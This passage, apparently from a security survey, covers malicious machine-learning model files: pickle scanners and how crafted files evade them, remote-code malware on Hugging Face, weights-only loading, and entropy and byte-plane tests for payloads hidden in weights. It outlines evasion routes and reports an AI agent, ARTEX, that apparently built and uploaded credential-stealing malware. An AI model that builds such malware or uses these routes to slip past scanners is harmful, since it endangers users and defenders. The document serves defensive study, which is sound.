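In the last part of the study, which concerned the lists, the researchers searched Python's own library and three common add-ons for functions that pass their arguments on to something dangerous. A language model wrote attacks for the candidates, and the researchers tested each one. Including some they added by hand, they found 133 usable functions. Three of the scanners missed all or nearly all of them. Protect AI's scanner missed 89%. Hugging Face's scanner shows users every import it finds, but Liu and colleagues doubt that this helps much, since many of the 133 have harmless-sounding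 names and people stop reading warnings that are usually wrong.

The researchers built every one of these files to get past scanners. The percentages therefore measure how well a skilled attacker could evade the scanners in 2025, and are a poor guide to how many of the malicious files already online the scanners would catch. Developers have since closed some of the gaps. Protect AI updated its scanner, and Keras fixed one of the routes. The developers of TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models on servers, replied that their route was an intended feature. NVIDIA closed one of two routes in its NeMo toolkit and postponed fixing the other for a year because a fix would have made the software unusable.

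In 2025, Sonatype and JFrog, two software security companies, published seven more flaws in PickleScan. Two concerned its list of forbidden modules and functions: one dangerous function was missing, and the scanner did not always recognise a forbidden module when a pickle imported only part of it. The other five concerned how it read files. PickleScan relied on the file extension to decide whether and how to scan a file, and it gave up on ZIP archives with small faults that PyTorch ignores. PickleScan's developer fixed all seven, but in February 2026 Ohayon and colleagues tried nine evasive files from *The Art of Hide and Seek* and found that only their own classifier read and classified all nine correctly.

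Apart from the gaps in the lists, these failures all happen because the scanner and the loader read the same file differently. They use separate code to unpack the archive, find the pickle and handle errors, and any difference can let the loader run a program that the scanner missed. The GGUF file that gguf-py and llama.cpp interpret differently is another example. Scanners could avoid many of these failures by using the loader's own unpacking code. A simpler precaution is to treat every scanning error as a failed inspection. PickleScan reported an error for ReversingLabs' broken pickle, and a user who rejected the file because of that error would have been safe.

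### Code beside the weights

An attacker can also put the code in a separate file in the model's repository. Repositories often include Python files, because a new kind of model may need code that the user's software does not yet have. In the Transformers library, the model's configuration file can name these Python files. If the user has set the trust_remote_code option, the library runs them before reading any weights.

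On 24 November 2026 JFrog found repositories on Hugging Face that used this option to steal passwords and access keys from servers. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the case. The first model posed as a version of Llama 3.2 and contained several copies of the same malicious code, in Python files and in two pickles. Its chat template also tried to run code. Transformers blocks this by running templates in a sandbox, but some server programs do not use one. Attackers can try the same thing with the chat template of a GGUF file.

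JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's machine and published the agent's access key and database password.

Five hours later the same account published a second model, this time without weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The model contained no pickle for a pickle scanner to examine, and every method that tests weights would also have been useless. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

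A similar case in May 2026 reached many more people. HiddenLayer's *Malware found in trending Hugging Face repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI release with an added Python script. On Windows, the script downloaded and ran a program that steals passwords. The repository had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, although only users who ran the script on Windows were at risk. In both cases, a defender would have had to read the Python files in the repository, as with any unknown software.

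### Weights-only loading and the move to safetensors

PyTorch defends against malicious pickles with weights-only loading, which uses a restricted pickle machine that can import only a short list of functions needed to rebuild tensors and simple Python objects. Because all other imports are blocked, a scanner no longer has to recognise the attack in advance. The loader also does the check itself, which removes the mismatch between how a separate scanner and the loader read the file. PyTorch made this mode the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. According to ThreatRoundup, it blocks both pickles in the JFrog case.

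The restricted machine can itself have faults. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed that a malicious file could run code even in weights-only mode in versions up to 2.5.1. Anyone who had switched the mode on in those versions was not fully protected until they updated to 2.6.

A more common problem is that weights-only loading blocks some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that it would block. People had downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Users can add functions to the permitted list, but they have to judge for themselves whether those functions are safe. Some libraries, including NeMo and the text-analysis library Flair, instead switch the protection off to load their own models. Someone who loads a model through one of these libraries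 may therefore have no protection, even with a current version of PyTorch, and no reason to suspect the problem.

Safetensors doesn't use the pickle machine, but pickle files are still common. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and 21% offered only pickle files. Ohayon and colleagues report that over two recent quarters users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle files to Hugging Face, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files. These figures overstate how many people load pickled weights. Many repositories contain both formats, and Transformers normally chooses safetensors when it can. The uploads also include files without weights, such as automatically saved training settings. An old pickle file left beside a safetensors copy is still a risk for anyone whose software loads the pickle.

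Converting a pickle to safetensors is also risky, because the converter has to load the pickle first. Hugging Face runs an automatic conversion service that proposes converted files to model owners. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer built a malicious PyTorch model that let it impersonate the service. An attacker could have used this to propose altered files to any model owner who trusted the service. Defenders should convert untrusted pickles on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or access keys.

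A safetensors file also leaves out the code that defines the model's architecture. If the user's software does not include that code, it often comes from the same repository through `trust_remote_code`. Converting such a model to safetensors removes executable code from the weight file but not from the download.

Weights-only loading, like safetensors, places no restriction on the values of the weights, so it does not stop a payload hidden in them.

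## Entropy and what it cannot tell apart

Byte accounting can reveal a block of data that belongs to no tensor, but not what the block contains. A common next step is to measure the block's entropy, which depends on how evenly it uses the 256 possible byte values. Encrypted and compressed data both score close to the maximum, while text and ordinary program code score well below it. Some model owners encrypt their weights for legitimate reasons, so a high score does not necessarily indicate an attack.

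### Measuring entropy

If byte value i makes up a share pᵢ of a block, the block's Shannon entropy in bits per byte is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where the sum covers every value that occurs in the block.

A block that repeats a single byte has an entropy of 0, because that byte's share is 1 and log₂ 1 is 0. In a block with four equally common values, each value has a share of 1/4 and adds 1/4 × 2 = 0.5, so the entropy is 2. If all 256 values are equally common, the entropy is 8, the maximum. A block of random bytes usually falls slightly short of 8, because chance makes some values more common than others.

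Byte entropy does not depend on the order of the bytes. A block that repeatedly counts from 0 to 255 scores exactly 8 bits per byte, higher than almost any encrypted block, even though anyone who has seen the first few bytes can predict the rest.

A small payload barely changes the entropy of a whole file. A 10-megabyte encrypted archive, for example, makes up only 0.2% of a 5-gigabyte model. Instead of measuring the whole file at once, scanners can slide a window along it and plot the entropy at each position. *Leveraging CNNs and Entropy-Based Feature Selection to Identify Potential Malware Artifacts* (Wee, 2025) uses 12,544-byte windows and moves them 3,136 bytes at a time. The windows overlap, so a short encrypted stretch is more likely to fall entirely within one.

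Wee sets a separate threshold for each file, at 1.5 standard deviations above the average of its windows. If no window exceeds the threshold, the method takes the highest one. This suits the method's purpose, which is to pick out the most distinctive parts of known malware for a classifier. It would work less well for finding payloads, because it selects something from every file, including clean ones.

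### Why the threshold depends on the window

Random bytes fall further short of 8 in a small window than in a large one. For a window of N bytes, the average shortfall is approximately

(256 − 1) / (2N ln 2).

With N = 4,096 this is 255/5,678, or 0.045, so truly random bytes score about 7.955.

| Window in bytes | Average entropy of random bytes |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 7.82 |
| 4,096 | 7.955 |
| 12,544 | 7.985 |
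| 65,536 | 7.997 |

A scanner that flags every window scoring above 7.99 will find encrypted data with 65,536-byte windows but practically none with 4,096-byte windows, because random windows of the smaller size average 7.955, with a standard deviation of only about 0.004. A threshold therefore has to be set for a specific window size. Larger windows give steadier scores, but they show the edges of a block less precisely, and a payload much shorter than the window can be averaged out.

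### Thresholds from malware analysis

The method comes from the search for packed malware. A packed program is compressed or encrypted and restores itself when it runs. In 2007 the developers of a tool called Bintropy took 100 ordinary Windows programs, packed them with three different tools, and encrypted another set of copies. They measured each file's entropy in 256-byte blocks, ignoring blocks that were mostly zeros.

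| Type of file | Average entropy | Average of the highest block |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 4.347 | 4.715 |
| Ordinary programs | 5.099 | 6.227 |
| Packed programs | 6.801 | 7.233 |
| Encrypted programs | 7.175 | 7.303 |

Bintropy labels a program as packed or encrypted if its average exceeds 6.677 and its highest block exceeds 7.199.

The score for encrypted programs looks low only because the blocks are so short. An exact calculation for 256 random bytes gives an average of 7.175, the same as the measured figure. The formula above gives 7.28 because it is too rough for such short blocks. Bintropy's thresholds are therefore too low for larger windows.

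The calculation behind Bintropy's entropy limit of 6.677 does not support its developers' expectation that it would miss only 0.005% of packed programs. The limit is the lower end of a confidence interval for the average score of packed programs, and individual scores vary far more than the average does. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the width of the interval implies that about a third or more of packed programs fall below the limit.

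Later work found many such cases. For *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem* (2020), Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues collected 50,000 malicious Windows programs. In each one, the whole file, every section and any appended data had entropy below 7.0, a threshold that several tools use. The researchers ran the programs in a virtual machine and found that more than 30% unpacked code in memory. A classifier that used every static feature proposed in earlier research could not reliably identify these programs either. Because the sample included only low-entropy programs, the 30% figure is not the share of all packed malware that escapes an entropy test.

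Weak encryption explains some low scores. XOR encryption combines each byte with a byte of a key. A one-byte key only swaps byte values for one another, so the entropy stays the same. Mantovani and colleagues found that ordinary program code had an average entropy of 6.2. A random two-byte key raised this to 6.7, and a three-byte key was needed to reach 7.0.

A low entropy score does not rule out encrypted content in a block, because processing the data after encryption can lower the score. Inserting a zero byte after every encrypted byte reduces the entropy to about 5 bits per byte. Base64 text cannot score much above 6 because it uses only 64 characters and a padding sign.

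### Chi-square, serial correlation and trial compression

The chi-square test also starts from the byte counts. It compares the count Nᵢ of each value with E = N/256, the count expected if all values are equally likely:

χ² = Σ (Nᵢ − E)² / E.

Random bytes give an average χ² of 255 with a standard deviation of about 23. Neither figure depends much on the window size, so a threshold is easier to set for chi-square than for entropy. When the counts are nearly even, 8 − H is approximately χ²/(2N ln 2), and substituting the average of 255 for χ² gives the window correction.

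Chi-square also makes small deviations easier to detect in long blocks. If half of the byte values are 2% too common and the other half 2% too rare, χ² rises by fewer than two points in 4,096 bytes, which is indistinguishable from chance. In a megabyte it rises by about 420, far more than chance would produce. The entropy falls by only 0.0003 in either case, which a scanner that rounds to two decimals would miss.

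Two other tests take the order of the bytes into account. Serial correlation measures how closely each byte's value tracks the next one's, on a scale from −1 to 1. Trial compression runs the block through an ordinary compressor to see whether it shrinks. The block that counts from 0 to 255 shows the difference:

| Block of 4,096 bytes | Entropy | Chi-square | Serial correlation | Trial compression |
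|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated count from 0 to 255 | 8 | 0 | 0.98 | Shrinks greatly |
| Encrypted data | About 7.955 | About 255 | Near 0 | Does not shrink |
| Well-compressed data | Close to 7.955 | 255 or somewhat more | Near 0 | Hardly shrinks |

The count fails three of the four tests, since a chi-square of 0 means its values are spread far more evenly than chance would produce. None of the tests clearly distinguishes the encrypted block from the compressed one.

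### Separating compressed from encrypted data

De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data*, studied how to distinguish the two using 400 million file fragments of 512 bytes to 8 kilobytes. The fragments came from encrypted files and from many compressed formats, including archives, images, audio and video. In their entropy comparison at 2,048 bytes, PNG was the only format whose entropy range did not overlap with that of encrypted data.

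The researchers then trained EnCoD, a neural network that takes the frequencies of all 256 byte values as input instead of one summary figure. It distinguished compressed from encrypted fragments with about 82% accuracy at 512 bytes and 92% at 8 kilobytes. Chi-square alone did poorly at every size. A majority vote among the randomness tests published by NIST, the US standards institute, matched EnCoD only at 8 kilobytes. HEDGE, which combines chi-square with three of the NIST tests, remained about ten percentage points less accurate than EnCoD.

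These figures leave out xz, a format with very strong compression. On xz fragments of up to 2 kilobytes, every method was right about half the time, no better than guessing. EnCoD reached about 70% accuracy at 8 kilobytes. An attacker can choose xz, so the xz results may be a better guide to detecting hidden payloads than the overall average.

EnCoD ignores the order of the bytes, although compression leaves traces there, such as references back to earlier passages. *When Entropy Is Not Enough* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces Triumvir, which combines a network that uses byte frequencies, one that processes the bytes in sequence, and one that treats them as an image. It beat the earlier methods by up to 4.5 percentage points. Even if the whole gain came on 512-byte fragments, Triumvir would still mislabel about one in seven of them.

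Overall accuracy can also hide an imbalance between the two kinds of error. *Approaches to the classification of high entropy file fragments* (Penrose, Macfarlane and Buchanan, 2013) reported correct results for 97% of encrypted fragments but only 78% of compressed ones. Compressed data are far more common than encrypted data on most computers. Given 900 compressed and 100 encrypted fragments, a method with these error rates would label 295 as encrypted, and 198 of those would be compressed.

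Someone examining a weight file usually has more than a short fragment to test. A hidden program or archive may be several megabytes long, which gives chi-square a better chance of picking up small deviations. The examiner can also try to decompress the block, which works for the Deflate-compressed trojan in one of the Mir2k models. If decompression fails, the block may still be compressed, because the attacker may have used an unusual format or removed the data the decompressor needs to start.

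### Openly encrypted models

Companies encrypt models to stop others from copying them. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) used high entropy as a sign of such protection in a study of 46,753 Android apps. Its tool, ModelXRay, found 1,468 apps with machine-learning models stored on the phone. The tool set aside files in known compressed formats and counted a model as encrypted if the entropy of the whole file reached 7.99. By this test, 866 of the apps protected their models. Of the 6,522 individual models, 4,254 were unprotected, which is 65%, although the paper prints 77%.

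The researchers tested the method on 40 files, ten of which were encrypted models. The encrypted files all scored close to 8, whereas unencrypted models in one Chinese app store typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Even a crude threshold can work with a gap that wide. But 7.99 was the encrypted files' average score, so some of the ten probably scored below it. The window correction also applies to whole files. Random files shorter than about 18 kilobytes score below 7.99 on average, and ModelXRay accepted models as small as 8 kilobytes.

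A second experiment offers a rough check on the results. Sun and colleagues ran 23 of the Google Play apps with supposedly encrypted models and tried to copy the decrypted models from memory. They succeeded with nine. Two apps turned out not to use encryption, and one did not use machine learning. They got no result for the other 11, mostly for practical reasons such as apps that would not install. ModelXRay was therefore wrong about three of the 12 apps with a clear outcome, but 12 apps are too few for a reliable error rate.

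An entropy scan also misses some kinds of protection. One developer in the study left a malware-detection model readable but encrypted the list of its input features. Others disguise a model by removing its descriptive text but leave the weights unchanged. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) reports that 10.63% of models in iOS apps are obfuscated, and an entropy scan would not necessarily reveal them.

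Some newer formats declare their encryption. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends safetensors so that a model's owner can encrypt each tensor with its own key. The header remains readable. It lists the encrypted tensors and the source of the master key, and includes a digital signature that exposes any later change to the header. An encrypted tensor keeps its original length, so byte accounting finds nothing unusual. An ordinary safetensors loader can load the file, but the numbers are useless without the key. In the prototype, encrypting all 399 tensors of Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, added only 99 kilobytes. Intel's OpenVINO, Microsoft's Windows ML and CoreWeave's Tensorizer also support encrypted models.

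CryptoTensors also lets the owner encrypt only some of the tensors. An entropy scan would show a few tensors close to 8 bits per byte among ordinary ones, as it would if an attacker had declared an encrypted archive as a tensor. The header should record the encryption, but an attacker can fill in the same fields, and the signature is only as trustworthy as the signer. A defender needs the key to decrypt the tensor and examine it like any other, and otherwise has to rely on the supplier's word.

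If the header declares no encryption, a tensor's values can help reveal hidden data. When a loader reads random bits as FP32 or BF16 numbers, about four in ten have a magnitude above a million. Weights that large would stop almost any network from working, so if the model works normally, it is probably not using that tensor, and the defender has good reason to suspect a payload.

Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, used a similar check instead of entropy when they examined 1,137 model files and related data files from Apple devices and system software. They sampled up to 64 kilobytes from each of 687 blocks of weights and read the sample as FP32 numbers. A block passed if at least 95% of the numbers were finite and their standard deviation was below a million. Random data would meet the first condition, since only one bit pattern in 256 means infinity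 or "not a number", but its standard deviation would be far above a million.

Of the 687 blocks, 281 passed, 43 of them only because every number in the sample was the same. Three others held 16-bit numbers, and 37 were too small to test. The remaining 366 did not look like ordinary floating-point weights, so an automatic rule might have reported more than half of Apple's blocks as suspicious. Agyemang and colleagues read them with software written for each format and recognised no encryption. Ninety-two of the entries belonged to decision-tree models, which store their data differently from neural networks.

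When a region has high entropy, an examiner has to find out which tensor or gap it lies in, what number format the header gives for it, and whether a known tool writes such data. The entropy score helps locate regions to examine, but it is not enough to call a region encrypted, let alone malicious.

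## What ordinary weights look like, bit by bit

Detecting unusual weights requires a baseline from ordinary weights in the same number format. An ordinary BF16 weight has about 10.6 bits of entropy out of a possible 16, and nearly all of the shortfall is in the exponent. Encrypted data read as BF16 has the full 16 bits. This difference is the easiest statistical sign of foreign data in a tensor, but it shrinks as models use fewer bits per weight.

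### The distribution of weights

The weights in a large matrix cluster around zero in something close to a bell curve, with about as many positive as negative. Finn's *In search of wasted bits* reports measurements of open models from nine developers, with 0.6 billion to 1.4 trillion weights each. In models with 8 or more bits per weight, the most common magnitudes lay between 2⁻⁷ and 2⁻⁶, or roughly 0.008 to 0.016. When Finn shifted and rescaled the distributions to the same centre and width, almost all fell on one curve.

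Trained weights have heavier tails than a bell curve, in which only about one weight in 16,000 lies more than four standard deviations from zero. *LCT* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compressed the exponents of NVIDIA's Nemotron-H-8B with codes designed for different distributions. For the feed-forward matrices, a code designed for a bell curve needed 4.18 bits per exponent, while one designed for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and thicker tails, needed 3.40. The bell-curve code gives large weights very long codewords, so its poor result means that the model has more large weights than a bell curve would. A scanner that flags every weight beyond four standard deviations as an anomaly will therefore flag clean models.

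Several kinds of tensor do not follow the curve at all:

- Normalisation weights rescale the values that pass between layers. They start at one and usually stay positive, so their sign bits have almost no entropy and their exponents take only a few values. Some models store the difference from one instead, which puts the numbers near zero.
- Biases are constants that a layer adds to its result. They start at zero and can grow much larger than the weights around them.
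- Embeddings, the rows of the vocabulary table, vary in size because training updates the rows for common words far more often than those for rare ones.
- Rows for unused tokens may still hold their random starting values, or they may be zeros or copies of a single row.
- Pruned weights are exactly zero, because pruning removes the connections that matter least.

Normalisation weights are a tiny part of a model. The seven-billion-weight Llama 2 has 65 such tensors of 4,096 numbers each, which make up 0.004% of its weights. Unused rows, such as the 399 spare rows in Qwen2.5, can take up more space. Any of the innocent patterns there would explain the contents, whereas an encrypted payload would have exponents spread over the whole range. A defender can also check pruned tensors for weights with an exponent field of zero and a nonzero mantissa. Such weights are smaller in magnitude than 10⁻³⁷,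 and thousands of them among exact zeros would need an explanation.

Finn found another exception in a handful of mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only a few of their many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Some experts were "dead", with weights so close to zero that Finn had to leave them out of the comparison.

Ordinary matrices differ even within one model. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) sampled 48 chunks of 256 kilobytes from the largest tensors in each of six models and compared their exponent histograms in pairs. Depending on the model, 14% to 50% of the pairs were nearly identical, while others were very different. A defender should therefore compare a tensor with others that have the same role, such as the same matrix in neighbouring layers, before comparing it with the whole model.

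### Measured entropy of the sign, exponent and mantissa

Most measurements of weight entropy come from research on model compression. In *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of the sign, exponent and mantissa separately in the main matrices of recent language models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. The sign and mantissa had nearly as much entropy as their 1 and 7 bits allow. The exponent had about 2.6 bits of entropy out of a possible 8, and only about 40 of its 256 possible values occurred.

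Other studies have found similar results. *ZipServ* (2026), also a compression study, found that in three language models the three most common exponents covered more than 67% of the weights and the seven most common more than 95%. Zhu and colleagues found that in the six largest groups of weights in Nemotron-H-8B, 9 to 11 exponent values covered at least 99%.

| Measurement | Models | Exponent entropy in bits |
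|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Main matrices of recent language models | About 2.6 |
| Finn | BF16 models from four developers | About 2.6, in a band 0.05 wide |
| *ZipServ* | Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small 24B, Qwen2.5 32B | 2.57 to 2.74 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Nemotron-H-8B | 2.58 to 2.70 |
| Bravo and colleagues | Language, vision and speech models | 2.69 to 3.35 |

Nikulin's *Unweight* (Cloudflare technical report, April 2026) also gives an exponent entropy of 2.6 bits but takes the figure from earlier work. Its own results support the figure indirectly, since its method shrinks the feed-forward matrices of Llama 3.1 8B by about 30% and an entropy of 2.6 bits would allow at most 34%.

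The higher values from Bravo and colleagues probably come partly from pooling layers. If one layer has small weights and another has large ones, their combined exponents are more varied than those of either layer. In SigLIP 2 Base, a model that links images and text, the exponents took up 42.6% of their original space (3.4 bits each) with one code for the whole model, and 35.6% (2.85 bits each) with a separate code for each tensor. Measuring tensor by tensor therefore gives a steadier baseline than measuring a whole model.

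The mantissa carries slightly less than 7 bits of information; Bravo and colleagues measured 6.97. Within each exponent's range too, small magnitudes are more common than large ones, so more mantissas start with 0 than with 1. *EFloat* (2021) reported this bias in trained embedding models. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 58% of the leading mantissa bits are 0. The bias shrinks quickly from one bit to the next, and in the lowest bits of an FP32 weight it is far too small to matter.

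### Why the exponent has about 2.6 bits

The exponent field records which interval between consecutive powers of two a weight's magnitude falls in, such as 1/64 to 1/32. Its entropy depends only on how the weights divide among these intervals. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/64, which is typical of a language model, the intervals contain these shares of the weights:

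| Magnitude | Exponent field | Share of weights | Contribution to entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 to 1/16 | 122 | 4.5% | 0.203 |
| 1/64 to 1/32 | 121 | 27.2% | 0.511 |
| 1/128 to 1/64 | 120 | 30.0% | 0.521 |
| 1/256 to 1/128 | 119 | 18.6% | 0.451 |
| 1/512 to 1/256 | 118 | 9.8% | 0.328 |
| 1/1,024 to 1/512 | 117 | 5.0% | 0.215 |
| 1/2,048 to 1/1,024 | 116 | 2.5% | 0.133 |
| All others | 115 and below, 123 and above | 2.5% | 0.183 |

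Each share p contributes −p log₂ p bits, and the contributions add up to 2.545 bits, the same figure that Zhu and colleagues calculate. The shares fall by about half at each step towards zero, because the curve is almost flat there and each interval is half as wide as the one before. The shares almost vanish after two steps away from zero, because the curve drops so steeply in that direction.

The calculation also puts 97.5% of the weights in the seven most common exponents, close to the 96.4% that *ZipServ* found in Llama 3 and the 97.4% it found in the Mistral model. Heavier tails and a mixture of layer sizes would produce these small differences and the gap between 2.545 and 2.6 bits. A Laplace distribution has an exponent entropy of 2.83 bits, so real weights lie between the Laplace distribution and the bell curve, closer to the bell curve.

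The standard deviation itself hardly matters. Daniels, D'Ambrosia and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropy of Floating Point Numbers*, prove that multiplying all the numbers by a constant leaves their floating-point entropy almost unchanged. They approximate the entropy of a number X as

H ≈ p − ½ + h(X) − E[log₂|X|],

where p is the number of mantissa bits including the unstored leading 1, h(X) is the differential entropy, a measure of how widely X is spread, and the last term is the average logarithm of its magnitude. Doubling every weight adds 1 to h(X) and 1 to the average logarithm, so the two changes cancel. For a bell curve in BF16 the formula gives 7.5 + 2.05 + 0.92, or about 10.46 bits, close to the 10.6 that Finn measured. This is why models with different typical weight sizes give such similar readings.

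*ZipCCL* (2026), which compresses the data that processors exchange during training, predicts a layer's most common exponents from its standard deviation alone. A defender could make the same prediction for a suspect tensor and check whether its exponents match.

### The optimiser's influence

*Entropy of bfloat16 During Training* (Hariri, 2025) instead attributes the similar exponent entropy of large language models to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Hariri trained 15 small networks, one for each combination of five ways to set the starting weights and three optimisers. Networks trained with SGD, the simplest optimiser, ended with an exponent entropy of around 2.4 bits in the example Hariri shows. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, gave about 2.9 bits. AdamW, which also pulls every weight steadily towards zero, gave 2.4 to 2.6 bits whatever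 the starting weights. Most large language models are trained with AdamW, and Hariri concludes that this is why they all have an exponent entropy near 2.6 bits.

The experiment does show that an optimiser can change the exponent entropy. But the networks' exponent entropy was already about 2.5 bits before training, which is what bell-shaped starting weights would give, and AdamW left it roughly unchanged.

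Bravo and colleagues also suspect the optimiser, and their tests are consistent with this. They followed four kinds of network through 1,000 updates with four optimisers. Adam raised the entropy in the transformers and in the simplest network, while AdamW and Muon, a newer optimiser, kept it fairly stable. A model trained with Muon should therefore look much like one trained with AdamW, although training a large model takes far more than 1,000 updates.

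Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *To Compress or Not?*, attribute the low entropy to random noise in SGD, which they argue gives weights heavy tails. Their theory predicts that the exponent shares fall equally fast on both sides of the most common value. For the case they liken to a bell curve, it predicts that 60% of the weights share a single exponent. The exact share in that case is 30%, and the two sides are far from symmetrical. Weights do have heavy tails, but the exponent's low entropy can be explained without them. Even weights spread evenly between −1/64 and 1/64 would have an exponent entropy of only 2 bits.

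A defender needs to know the normal range of exponent entropy more than what causes the variation within it. An entropy of 3 bits in one tensor may reflect an unusual optimiser or a mixture of weight sizes, but such causes do not explain a value near 8 bits.

### Reading each byte plane separately

A scanner that works on bytes does not see the three fields. Safetensors and GGUF files normally store the lowest byte of each number first. The BF16 weight 0.15625 has the bits 0 01111100 0100000, which make up the bytes 20 and 3E in hexadecimal. The byte 20 holds the last exponent bit and the whole mantissa, and 3E holds the sign and the other seven exponent bits. All the first bytes taken together form one byte plane, and all the second bytes form another. The bell-curve shares give these readings:

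| Data | Bits in each byte | Entropy in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, first plane | Last exponent bit, 7 mantissa bits | 7.97 |
| BF16, second plane | Sign, first 7 exponent bits | 2.6 to 2.7 |
| BF16, all bytes together | | About 6.2 |
| FP32, first and second planes | Lowest 16 mantissa bits | 8 |
| FP32, third plane | Last exponent bit, first 7 mantissa bits | 7.97 |
| FP32, fourth plane | Sign, first 7 exponent bits | 2.6 to 2.7 |
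| FP32, all bytes together | | About 7.4 |

The entropy of all bytes together is higher than the average of the planes, which for BF16 would be 5.3 bits per byte. Byte entropy ignores position, so mixing the planes discards the information about which kind of byte comes next. Mixing them also makes different kinds of data look alike. A BF16 model has an entropy of about 6.2 bits per byte, the same as the ordinary program code that Mantovani and colleagues measured.

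If an attacker replaces an FP32 tensor with an encrypted archive, the entropy of all its bytes together rises from 7.4 to 8 bits per byte, which a scanner with a badly chosen threshold could miss, but the entropy of the fourth byte plane alone rises from 2.7 to 8. A block of encrypted data inside a BF16 tensor shows up just as clearly in the second byte plane, and plotting that plane's entropy along the tensor shows where the block starts and ends.

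Measuring the entropy of each byte plane separately also reveals low-entropy payloads that a search for high entropy would miss. If an attacker writes base64 text into the lowest byte of every FP32 weight, the entropy of that plane falls from 8 bits per byte to 6. The entropy of all the bytes together falls by only about 0.1, because the other three planes are unchanged. Encrypted data in the same place would change neither measurement, because that plane is already at the maximum of 8 bits.

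A scanner needs the correct number format from the header before it can separate the planes. FP16, another 16-bit format, has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, so its second plane includes two mantissa bits and measures about 5.5. A scanner that mistook FP16 for BF16 would report an ordinary tensor as suspicious.

The calculated readings also assume that each weight is independent of its neighbours. Finn found this to be a good approximation. Bravo and colleagues detected some dependence when they treated pairs of adjacent exponents as single symbols, which lowered the entropy by 0.007 to 0.235 bits per exponent, depending on the model. Weights in the same row or column can share a typical size, so a test that assumes full independence may find structure in a clean tensor.

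### Weights stored in eight or four bits

FP8 formats store each weight in one byte, usually with 1 sign bit, 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits. Finn measured an entropy of about 6.5 bits out of 8. Most of the lost precision comes from the mantissa, so the exponent still carries less information than its bits could hold. An encrypted block's entropy is therefore about 1.5 bits per byte higher than that of ordinary FP8 weights, a gap less than a third as large as in the second plane of a BF16 tensor.

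Compression results mostly agree with Finn's figure. Yang and colleagues losslessly shrank FP8 language models by 9.8% to 14.8%, and some image and video models by up to 26.9%. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (Heilper and Singer, 2025) gives conflicting results for FP8. Its abstract reports compression to 83% of the original size, or 6.6 bits per weight, but its experiments section reports 55% to 70%. The 83% figure is more plausible, because even 70% would mean 5.6 bits per weight, well below what Finn found.

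Integer formats use their bits more fully. GGUF's Q8_0 format scales each block so that the weight largest in magnitude becomes 127 or −127, which spreads the others over most of the available range. Weights with a bell-shaped distribution have about 7.7 bits of entropy per byte when stored this way, so an ordinary Q8_0 tensor would exceed every threshold borrowed from malware analysis.

A 4-bit code has only 16 possible values, and its entropy depends heavily on how the quantiser sets the scale. If a whole tensor shares one scale, it must cover the largest weight, so most of the others round to zero or close to it. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that plain 4-bit versions of language models could have as little as a tenth of the entropy that 4 bits allow. AWQ, a widely used method that gives each small group of weights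 its own scale, came within a factor of 1.1 to 1.3 of the maximum.

Finn found codes even closer to maximum entropy in models that their developers had released in 4-bit formats with a scale for each block. In FP4, which has 1 sign bit, 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit, the exponent had about 1.9 bits of entropy and the mantissa had the full 1 bit. Two such codes fit in a byte, so the entropy is about 7.8 bits per byte, out of a maximum of 8. Heilper and Singer tried to compress FP4 codes by regrouping their bits but saved no useful amount of space.

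NF4, a 4-bit format common in fine-tuning, is designed to give its codes full entropy. Its 16 levels are close together near zero and further apart at the edges, so that each would receive an equal share of normally distributed weights. The shares are not exactly equal, because the quantiser scales each block by its largest weight. With blocks of 64 normally distributed weights, the codes have nearly 3.9 bits of entropy out of 4.

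An encrypted block among quantised codes with about 7.8 bits of entropy per byte raises the reading by only about 0.2 bits per byte. This is less than the difference between quantisation methods, so the block doesn't stand out on an entropy plot. A chi-square test over a megabyte can still separate 7.8 bits from 8, but the defender has to know what the particular quantiser normally produces. Finn found that the codes in some INT4 and NVFP4 models were already close to maximum entropy, so an encrypted block in them may not be measurably different.

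The scales are more useful to check than the codes because neighbouring blocks have similar scales, which gives them structure even when the codes look random. Heilper and Singer found that the scales compress well. In an NVFP4 version of DeepSeek-R1, they took up 39 of 395 gigabytes, and compressing them reduced the size of the whole model by about 5%. In a Q8_0 tensor, a scanner can read the scale at the start of every block. Ordinary scales are never negative and fall within a narrow range. If encrypted data covered whole blocks, about half the scales would be negative and one in 32 would be infinite or "not a number". An attacker who changed only the codes would avoid this check.

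### Losslessly compressed weights

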